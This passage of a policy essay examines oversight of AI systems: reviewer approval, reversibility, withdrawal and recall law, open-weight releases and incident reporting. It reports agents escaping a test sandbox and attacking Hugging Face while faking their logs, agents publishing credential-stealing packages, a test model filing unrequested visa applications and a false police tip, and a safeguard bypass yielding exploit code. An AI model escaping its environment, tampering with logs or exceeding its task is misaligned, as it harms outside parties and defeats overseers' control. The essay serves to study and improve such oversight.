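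Rating a mammogram is harder than checking a bank transfer, so for many approvals reviewers may catch more mistakes than these figures suggest. But if the company's reviewers did as well as the experienced radiologists, they would still let through 27 or 28 of the 50 mistaken actions each day, and if they caught only 20%, they would let through 40.

The AI Act addresses automation bias by requiring providers to help overseers stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this focus on providers neglects how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. A nurse with forty patients waiting may know about automation bias and still accept the system's ranking of them because she has no time to question it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning that too many people see human oversight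 as "a panacea".

Better approval requests can help reviewers. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's examples, explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language. IMDA also suggests asking reviewers for a written reason before they approve or reject a high-risk action, and tracking how often they reject requests and how quickly they answer. A low rejection rate can mean that reviewers have stopped reading the requests or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. In the example, a perfect reviewer would reject only 0.5% of requests. To tell the difference, a company could mix in harmless test requests with known mistakes and count how many its reviewers catch.

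### Actions that only look reversible, and small steps that add up

To send only irreversible actions to a reviewer, the company has to know which ones they are. Suppose its software recognises 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the reversible ones. Then 500 irreversible actions a day go ahead with no approval. The reviewers also get 9,900 unnecessary requests, so their work takes about 162 hours instead of 83.

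The same kind of action can be reversible in one case and irreversible in another. IMDA gives scheduling a meeting as an example of an easily reversible action, and usually it is. But if an agent cancels a patient's scan by mistake, the clinic may give the slot to someone else within minutes, and the patient may wait months for another. IMDA warns that a change may be hard to reverse when it triggers obligations to other people, such as a contract. Submitting official forms can also be hard to undo. In one test, a model filed visa applications that nobody had requested, and withdrawing them would not necessarily have erased the records.

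A company can lower the risk by treating an action as irreversible unless it has tested a way to undo that action. Reviewers then get more requests at first, but the number should fall as the company tests more of its recovery procedures.

Actions that are harmless one at a time are harder to deal with. Suppose an agent deletes old versions of a contract to save space. Each deletion looks safe because another version remains, until the agent deletes the last one. OpenAI says more generally that when a model works on its own for hours, days or weeks, checking single actions no longer shows where it is heading.

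Approving the plan at the start helps only partly, because many decisions come later. Someone who approves a plan to free up storage, for example, hasn't approved deleting the last copy of a contract. Anthropic found that people in coding sessions made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run.

Limits on totals are a better safeguard where a company can count the harm. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that uses an agent to run its payroll, sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer before each monthly run. Its hardware blocks anything above the ceiling, according to IMDA. If an agent can make payments of up to €40 without approval, a daily limit of €400 stops it after ten payments of €40. Such a limit is much harder to set for a loss of privacy or trust, which has no obvious unit.

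### Making more actions reversible

The easiest way to oversee an irreversible action is often to make it reversible. Suppose 5,000 of the company's 10,000 irreversible actions a day are deletions and 3,000 are emails. The company could keep deleted files for 30 days in a folder that the agent can't empty, and hold emails for ten minutes before sending them. Only the other 2,000 actions would then need approval, so reviewers could spend two and a half minutes on each, instead of 30 seconds, in the same 83 hours.

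A delay also makes interruption practical. OpenAI's 35 seconds is fast enough to stop an email that is held for ten minutes, but not one that is sent immediately. A person or an automated monitor has to check the email during the delay, or the airline's passengers will still get the false news. The monitor can do most of this checking and pass doubtful cases to a person.

Some actions are poorly suited to delays. A hospital can't hold a sepsis alert for ten minutes, and a customer who asks a company to erase her data may not want it to keep a copy for another month. Backups don't help with every action either, since they can restore a database but can't undo the disclosure of a medical record that an agent sent to a stranger.

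For actions like these, companies can limit what the agent can do. An agent that answers questions about orders needs to be able to read the order database, but not to delete it. If an agent does need a dangerous tool, the system can refuse to run it when no reviewer is available, which IMDA recommends as the default. Refusing can cause harm in an emergency, so a hospital would need someone on call who can act without the agent.

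Some actions are so rare and so permanent that the agent doesn't need a tool for them. For example, a developer might publish a model's weights once or twice a year, and an employee could do it by hand in perhaps an hour.

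## Withdrawal, recall and the release of model weights

An employee who publishes a model's weights can't take them back, because other people may copy them within minutes. The most capable models are hosted, meaning they run on computers the developer controls or rents, so the developer can cut off every user at once. A regulator's options after release therefore depend heavily on whether the model is hosted or open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter its weights.

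### Powers to withdraw and recall

Under the EU AI Act, withdrawing an AI system means stopping its supply to new customers, while recalling it means getting it back from organisations that already have it, or disabling it. The developer of a hosted chatbot can do both by cutting off access. If a hospital runs a triage system on its own computers, the provider can stop selling the system but may need the hospital's staff to switch off the installed copy.

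Article 20 requires providers of high-risk systems to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall any system they have reason to think breaks the Act's rules. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Article 20 is in the Act's third chapter, so it won't apply to the triage system until December 2027.

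Under Article 79, a national authority that suspects an AI system is dangerous evaluates it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can take the system off the national market itself. The EU did not postpone this article, but an authority can only find a breach of duties that already apply, and most duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

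Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

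These procedures give companies a fair chance to respond, but they suit problems that develop over weeks. An authority can set a deadline shorter than 15 working days, and should do so when a system is putting patients at risk.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

The best-known withdrawal so far happened in the United States, where the government used export controls. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

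Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

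The order treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export that needed a licence. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what followed. The company trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) to block the reported technique. The classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

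The case shows how quickly a company can withdraw a hosted model, even one with a huge number of users. It is less clear that the withdrawal made anyone safer. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. If that is right, anyone could still download a model with the same ability after the order.

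Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the bypass look minor. The government may also have had little time to check the report, and if suspending a hosted model proves to be a mistake, it can correct that within weeks. These are decent reasons to act before checking, but they support a short suspension better than a long one.

Anthropic objected mainly to the process. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Export controls also suit this kind of danger poorly because they depend on a user's nationality, and the order was not aimed at American criminals, who could have used the same bypass.

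### What withdrawal leaves behind

People used Fable for three days before the order. Suppose one of them had used it on 10 June to find a flaw in a hospital's software. Losing access on 12 June would have stopped him from asking more questions, but he would still have had a description of the flaw. Only the hospital could have made that description useless, by fixing its software before he attacked.

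A model's outputs can remain in use after the model is withdrawn. If a regulator shuts down an image generator that someone used to make a fake nude of a schoolteacher, nobody can make new pictures with it, but her pupils still have the one already made. Another developer may also have trained a model on the withdrawn model's outputs, and that second model would keep what it learned from them.

Withdrawal can also hurt people who rely on the system. Suppose a clinic uses a hosted model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and suddenly loses access to it. Patients wait longer if pharmacists can do the checks by hand, but if the clinic no longer employs enough pharmacists, someone may get a dangerous combination and die. A regulator that orders an immediate withdrawal to prevent one irreversible harm could therefore cause another.

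Withdrawing only part of what a model does can reduce this danger. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, Anthropic's system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Similarly, an older model could check the clinic's prescriptions until the new one returns. This works only if the clinic has tested the older model beforehand.

Countries can also depend on a model. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that in July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited the American restrictions as a sign that Britain might be unable to rely on friendly countries for important technologies. In the House of Lords debate *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national AI institute, predicted that such restrictions would happen again. He proposed that the UK have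 its own model and not rely on Chinese ones.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people copy them to their own computers and to other websites. The developer can delete its download page, which stops some new users, but it can't find or disable the copies.

The developer also loses control of the safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers run alongside its models on computers it controls, so it could add a new one and protect every conversation from then on. Someone who downloads a model can run it without any classifier, and can train it a little further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove the safeguards of open-weight models easily. If the developer later publishes a safer version, criminals can keep using the old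 one.

Some open-weight models can be misused without such tampering. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

The time between a hosted model's release and the arrival of an open-weight equivalent gives companies warning. They can see what the hosted model can do and repair their defences before anyone can run an equivalent without safeguards.

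That period has become shorter for cyberattacks. AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A hospital group that needs six months to replace vulnerable software would have finished in time under the old gap but could be up to two months late under the new one. Attackers also benefit because, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes, these models are much cheaper to run.

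If the same gap applied to OpenAI's Astra, released on 3 September 2026, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities would appear between early January and early April 2027. OpenAI's monitoring and account bans would not cover that model.

This is only a rough guide, because AISI measured the gap on earlier models, and Kimi K3, the best open-weight model so far, was well behind the leading American models on cyberattacks. The gap may also differ between abilities. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that it is probably widening for AI research, because the leading companies have much stronger internal models and far more computing power. On this view, the urgent task is to stop those companies from building AI that improves itself beyond human control, which doesn't require a ban on open weights. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight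 models, but the point about computing power is reasonable. It offers little reassurance about ordinary criminals, who don't need to train a new model.

### Open weights under the EU Act and Code

The AI Act treats openness partly as a benefit and exempts developers that publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from some of its technical documentation requirements. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these open models have the same duties to assess and reduce risks as developers of hosted ones.

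The Act's preamble says that compliance may be harder to ensure after a model is released openly, and that early notice to the AI Office is especially important for such models. Article 93 still applies to them, but if the European Commission ordered a developer to recall an open-weight model, the developer could only delete its own copies and ask others to do the same. The threat of a fine is more useful before publication, when the developer can still decide not to release the weights.

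The EU Code of Practice does more to address this. Signatories must choose safeguards that suit how they release a model and that can withstand attacks, including attempts to train the safeguards away. That is a demanding standard for published weights. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data and giving access in stages, which can include withholding the weights at first.

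The Code also exempts a model's weights from its security standard if a more capable open-weight model is already available for download. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

### The missing "power to stop" in the UK

The UK has no law on the safety of the most capable AI models. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, describes the consequences. The ten gaps it identifies include a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment (under the heading "Power to stop") and insufficient safeguards for "irreversible release".

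AISI tests models, but it isn't a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. The committee points out that this cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release, or any action if AISI and a company disagree about safety. If AISI concluded that a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the developer thought the risk was small, AISI could advise the developer to wait but couldn't compel it to. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by Ritchie, also argues that AISI lacks this power.

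In January 2026, someone asked the government what it could do to delay or prohibit a release almost exactly like this one. The minister replied, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that the government believes in regulating AI "at the point of use". He mentioned a law that can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, legislation on chemical and biological incidents, and AISI's work with developers. Those measures may well be useful, but he named no power to stop a public release.

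The government has since become more open to new laws. In August, Kanishka Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In a letter to the committee's chair in September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit it to any particular measure.

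The committee was right to list the two gaps separately. The government could use a power to stop on a hosted model even after release, by ordering the developer to cut off British users. With open weights, it would have to use the power before publication. The power would also have to apply to the developer, and the committee notes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. If a Chinese company publishes a dangerous model, the UK can regulate how British organisations use it but can't prevent its release. This is a strong reason for international rules, and the committee is collecting evidence on how the UK could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.

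### The case for openness

Open weights let outsiders examine a model without asking its developer. AISI needs a company's permission to test a closed model before release, but anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it for as long as they like. Researchers can also repeat an old experiment on exactly the same model, which may be impossible with a hosted model that its developer has changed or withdrawn. Testing released weights comes too late to prevent the release, but testers can still warn the people who need to defend themselves.

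Openness also helps competition. Small firms can adapt open-weight models to their own needs, and customers will switch to these models if hosted competitors raise their prices too far. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, since users pay only for the computing power to run them. This is a notable concession because the company he heads, Anthropic, sells access to closed models. He also says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights.

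Users of an open-weight model also know that nobody can take it away. The order of 12 June would not have affected the clinic if it had been checking prescriptions with such a model on its own computers. The same permanence that makes a dangerous model so hard to deal with would have protected the clinic. A country that worries about losing access to American models has the same reason to want open ones.

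Restrictions in one country may also push users towards less careful developers elsewhere. Most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese. Hedlin therefore wants the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for them. If most users would otherwise choose a model like Kimi K3, a safer American alternative could reduce harm, though a criminal could still choose Kimi K3.

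Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, goes much further and proposes requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He thinks this would slow AI development, presumably because companies would earn less from models that anyone can copy. It might, but it would also make every public release irreversible, including that of Astra. Companies could also respond by keeping their most dangerous models for internal use, which the proposal allows.

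A more careful argument is that only the added risk of a release should count:

added risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

Publishing another model changes little if criminals can already get the same help from a textbook or an older model. Anthropic made much the same argument about its hosted model in June. An assessment of added risk should also count the benefits to defenders. A model that helps hospitals fix their software faster than criminals can attack it lowers risk on balance.

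The argument is sound for a single release but can be misleading for a series of them. Suppose criminals using existing open-weight models carry out 100 successful attacks a year, and each new model raises that number by 4%. The first adds four attacks, which may seem acceptable given its benefits. After 20 such releases, there are about 219 attacks a year. Since nobody can recall the earlier models, each one permanently raises the baseline for judging the next. A regulator could also compare each release with the tools available at a fixed date, as OpenAI does when it asks whether a risk is new compared with the tools of about 2021.

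### Options before and after publication

CFG's *Beyond the binary* looks for a path between fully open and fully closed models, and criticises treating openness as a goal in itself. Several measures could form part of such a path, but few still work once copies of the weights exist.

| Measure | Effect on copies already published | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | None | People can improve the model later |
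| Filtering training data | Continues in every copy | Users can supply the missing knowledge |
| Controls on hosting | Blocks some users | Others run the model privately |
| Controls on chips | Limits large-scale use | Small models need no special chips |
| Staged access | None | Delays the benefits of openness |

Before release, developers should test the model as an attacker would use it. A developer that tests only the version that refuses harmful requests learns little about what happens when someone trains the refusals away. Testers should remove the refusals first and give the model the tools an attacker would have.

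The US government's voluntary review of new frontier models reportedly exempts open-weight models made by US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The exemption may help those companies compete with Chinese developers, but it leaves out the releases that most need review, because nobody can reverse them. Making the review compulsory would raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

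A developer might filter a model's training data, for example by removing papers on making viruses more infectious, so that the model never learns from them. A user who trains away the model's refusals would still have to find those papers and train the model on them or include them in requests. Filtering is probably most useful for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge. It is much less promising for cyberattacks, which draw on the same programming skills that ordinary customers want.

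After a model's weights are published, a government can still put pressure on the companies that provide computing power. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work at this stage, but only at the right chokepoints. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, so a company that rents it out could refuse to run a dangerous one. Hedlin notes that others are small enough for a personal device. No hosting company or chip supplier can stop someone from running those on a laptop.

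Banning businesses from using a model is less useful. Some US officials have reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would restrict law-abiding companies, but it would not stop a criminal gang abroad from using the models to rob an American bank.

Staged access keeps the most options open. A developer could host a model for six months, watch how people try to misuse it, and publish the weights only if it finds nothing serious. In the meantime, it could give outside researchers secure access to the weights to examine the model. If someone found a dangerous ability before publication, the developer could still switch the model off. However, a clinic that wanted its own copy would have to wait six months, and the developer would need to set the conditions for publication at the start. Otherwise, it could keep postponing for commercial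 reasons.

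## Incident reporting and near misses

A developer that hosts a model for six months before publishing its weights learns from the delay only if someone tells it what goes wrong. Regulators and rival developers depend on reports even more, because they can't see what happens inside the company. But incident reports are written after the event, so if the first harm is irreversible, a report can only help protect others.

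### What a report can still do

Suppose 30 hospitals use the same AI triage system. It gives low priority to a woman with an unusual kind of heart attack, and she dies in the waiting room. A report can't help her, but if her hospital files one the same day, the other 29 can check whether anyone with similar symptoms is still waiting. Their nurses can examine such patients themselves until the provider corrects the fault, and other companies can test their own systems for it.

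Incident reports reveal patterns. One death a year involving the same AI system may look like bad luck to each hospital, but an authority that receives 30 such reports will suspect the system. The European Commission wants the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems to provide this kind of early warning and to hold providers accountable.

Some harms are still unfolding when somebody reports them. If an AI agent has copied a company's passwords, the company can change them before anyone uses them, provided it hears quickly. But warnings can come late. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare statistics portal but waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), an article for the think tank CEPA. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have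 shared its preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

### How many accidents a report can prevent

Suppose a fault would cause ten similar accidents if nobody learned from any of them. Someone reports the first, and the lessons prevent 60% of the other nine:

0.6 × (10 − 1) = 5.4 accidents avoided

The remaining 4.6 still happen, including the first. If two more accidents happen before the lessons reach everyone, the lessons can help with only seven, and the number avoided falls to 4.2.

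For a harm that would happen only once, the same formula gives 0.6 × (1 − 1) = 0, because even a perfect report would have no second accident to prevent.

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. Suppose ten accidents would otherwise occur, and the lessons from a report prevent 60% of those still to come. Reporting a near miss before the first accident would prevent six on average, compared with 5.4 if the lessons came from the first accident. The improvement is much larger for a harm that would happen only once, because lessons from the harm itself come too late to prevent it. If the chance of that harm was 10%, the same lessons from a near miss would reduce it to 4%.

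Near-miss reporting can only prevent a disaster if somebody files a report. Suppose a fault produces five near misses before the disaster, and staff have a 30% chance of reporting each one. The chance that they report at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so the chance of disaster falls from 10% to about 5%.

These figures also assume that the near misses and the disaster have the same cause. An agent emailing the wrong customer is little evidence of whether a model will help someone design a virus. Some disasters may come without any near miss, and reporting can't prevent those.

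### Who must report, and how quickly

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authority where the incident happened | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents | 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
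| EU Code | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | August 2025 for the underlying legal duty; August 2026 for its enforcement |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
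| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | DIGIT, a new state agency | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules on those systems, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives the two later dates in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The dates are easy to get wrong because the article is outside the chapter that the EU postponed, and older guides, such as one by the law firm Jones Walker, say it takes effect in August 2026. If the triage system causes a death next month, Article 73 won't oblige its provider to report it, though other laws, such as those on medical devices, may.

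Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code sets a deadline in days for developers who sign it.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Wei and Heim found that only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California has since passed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to "report any critical safety incident" involving their frontier models (text as reproduced by Counsel Stack). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, whose 72-hour reporting deadline takes effect at the start of 2027.

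A report can come late even under a short deadline, because the deadline generally runs from when the company discovers the incident. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Under a 72-hour deadline, the police would still have waited about two months. If a false tip sent officers to someone's home, the harm would usually be done by then.

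### The Hugging Face breach and California's threshold

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and meant to keep them in an isolated test environment, but the agents got out. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face while looking for information about the test. Nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

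Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. At that point it was unclear whether the models had taken customers' data, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Even after a company repairs its servers, it can't be sure of recovering every copy of stolen data.

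A deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. Two of these, theft of model weights and loss of control, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third requires harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths. The breach injured nobody, and the known financial damage was limited.

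The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. KQED reads the exception for tests as covering OpenAI's experiment. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, are less sure, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, and deception or an attack on a real company arguably fell outside its design. They think the condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet.

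That condition is also badly suited to an initial report, because a developer often can't tell whether an incident shows greater risk until someone has investigated it, and authorities need the report to know there is something to investigate.

California's legislators chose the narrow definition. According to an Assembly analysis, changes to the bill limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. It is reasonable to exclude a stolen laptop or a phishing email, but a law on frontier AI should cover events like hundreds of agents leaving a test and attacking another company, because the next attack might hit a hospital.

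### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, though it is unclear whether the Act's definition of a serious incident required this. Hugging Face doesn't count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and the clause on serious harm to property appears to cover only physical objects.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, a LawAI article by Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, argues that the breach was reportable anyway. The European Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. They also mention models copying out their own weights, which suggests that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code uses similar wording. Neither document is binding, but Bastians and Herbosch point out that the reporting duty exists to keep regulators informed of systemic risks, and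 a narrow definition would defeat that purpose.

A second difficulty is that the Act generally covers models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Bastians and Herbosch think Sol's part in the breach was probably enough for the Act to apply, because the definition includes indirect causes. A breach involving only internal models might never have reached the AI Office. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, other lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Act altogether.

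Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents that both companies had supplied voluntarily insufficient, and sent them requests for information. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Answers to these questions are more useful for preventing further breaches than a description of the incidents alone.

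OpenAI did not formally report the RubyGems incident or its agents' use of a German website, both from May 2026. The agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, according to Bastians and Herbosch. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

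Both incidents came before the July attack on Hugging Face. An official who learned in May that OpenAI's agents were acting on outside websites could have asked how well the company isolated its tests, and that might have prevented the attack. But reporting alone may not have been enough, because someone also had to act on the warning. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, and the testing continued.

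### The visa applications and the federal response

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's public website and submitted that instead. The State Department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

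This incident would be even harder to report under California's definition than the Hugging Face breach, since no one was hurt and the model wasn't obviously deceiving anyone. But it is a useful near miss, because if the same model had been practising on bank transfers or prescriptions, a bank or pharmacy might have processed them.

The White House's task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. The demand has political weight, but Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents.

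In mid-October, NIST published voluntary practices for training and testing advanced agents with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Hoefer, they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the controls limiting its task or keeping it under human oversight. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It doesn't count if the main cause is a hacker's hidden instructions, because the agent isn't acting on its own.

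A control near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can share information about both incidents and near misses with the three agencies. An agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails can therefore be worth reporting, even though it harmed nobody. Reporting that includes near misses is much better suited to irreversible harm than a threshold based on deaths.

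Under the practices, a company should next preserve evidence, work out what the agents did, look for the root cause, and strengthen its controls before it resumes operation. It should also keep logs that are hard to tamper with, which matters because some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach faked parts of their own activity logs. However, a company can ignore all of these practices without penalty.

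### What aviation learned from a near miss

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn those at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

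The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send accounts of mistakes and close calls to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before it shares the lessons. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

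It is hard to say how many lives this has saved, because aircraft, warning systems and training also improved over the decades in which flying became far safer. The 1974 crash is good evidence that a near miss can reveal the cause of a later disaster, and that a warning can fail to prevent the disaster if it stays inside one company, but a single case can't show how often that happens.

Learning from incidents is also harder in AI than in aviation because a developer may replace a model within months, while airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades. The new model may fail differently, so lessons about the old one may go out of date quickly. What developers learn about the environment a model runs in should stay useful for longer. For example, a developer that learns how agents escaped from another company's tests can check its own test environment, whichever model it is running.

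### Proposals for better reporting

Existing proposals for AI incident reporting often conflict, as Wei and Heim observe, partly because they serve different policy goals. An official who has to warn hospitals needs a brief report immediately, while one investigating whether the provider was negligent needs records and testimony, which take months to gather. It makes sense to ask for a short notice first and the details later.

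Most critics agree that the law should require reports before anyone is hurt. GovAI recommends including near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. LawAI has proposed a list of events for SB 53 that developers would have to report whether or not they cause harm:

- unauthorised access to, changes to or copying of unreleased model weights
- a model getting around its developer's controls
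- a cyberattack by a model acting on its own
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it

Developers can observe the listed events directly, so they have less need to judge whether catastrophic risk has increased. They would also report near misses and anything else they consider important for public safety or national security. The list is the stronger part of the proposal, because a company that doesn't want to report an unlisted event can always decide that it wasn't important.

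LawAI would also apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including unreleased ones. SB 53 covers only incidents involving models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it isn't publicly known whether the main model in the Hugging Face breach exceeded that threshold. As training becomes more efficient, smaller models will be able to do the same damage.

Open-weight models need a different solution, since their developers often can't see what people do with them. Matias and Zhang propose collecting reports from every organisation involved in deploying a model. If a hospital runs an altered copy of an open-weight model on its own computers, the hospital or its software supplier may be the only one able to report a failure.

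SB 53 requires an incident report to include only a brief description of the incident, when it happened, why it must be reported, and whether the model was in internal use. LawAI wants California to be able to follow up by demanding records and testimony, examining the systems involved, and publishing its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. They would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting them by not looking for them.

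GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, but EU rules don't require such investigations. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach shows why they would help. OpenAI allowed two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' activity from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards were or how well it responded. They could therefore learn a lot about what the agents did, but much less about why OpenAI hadn't stopped them.

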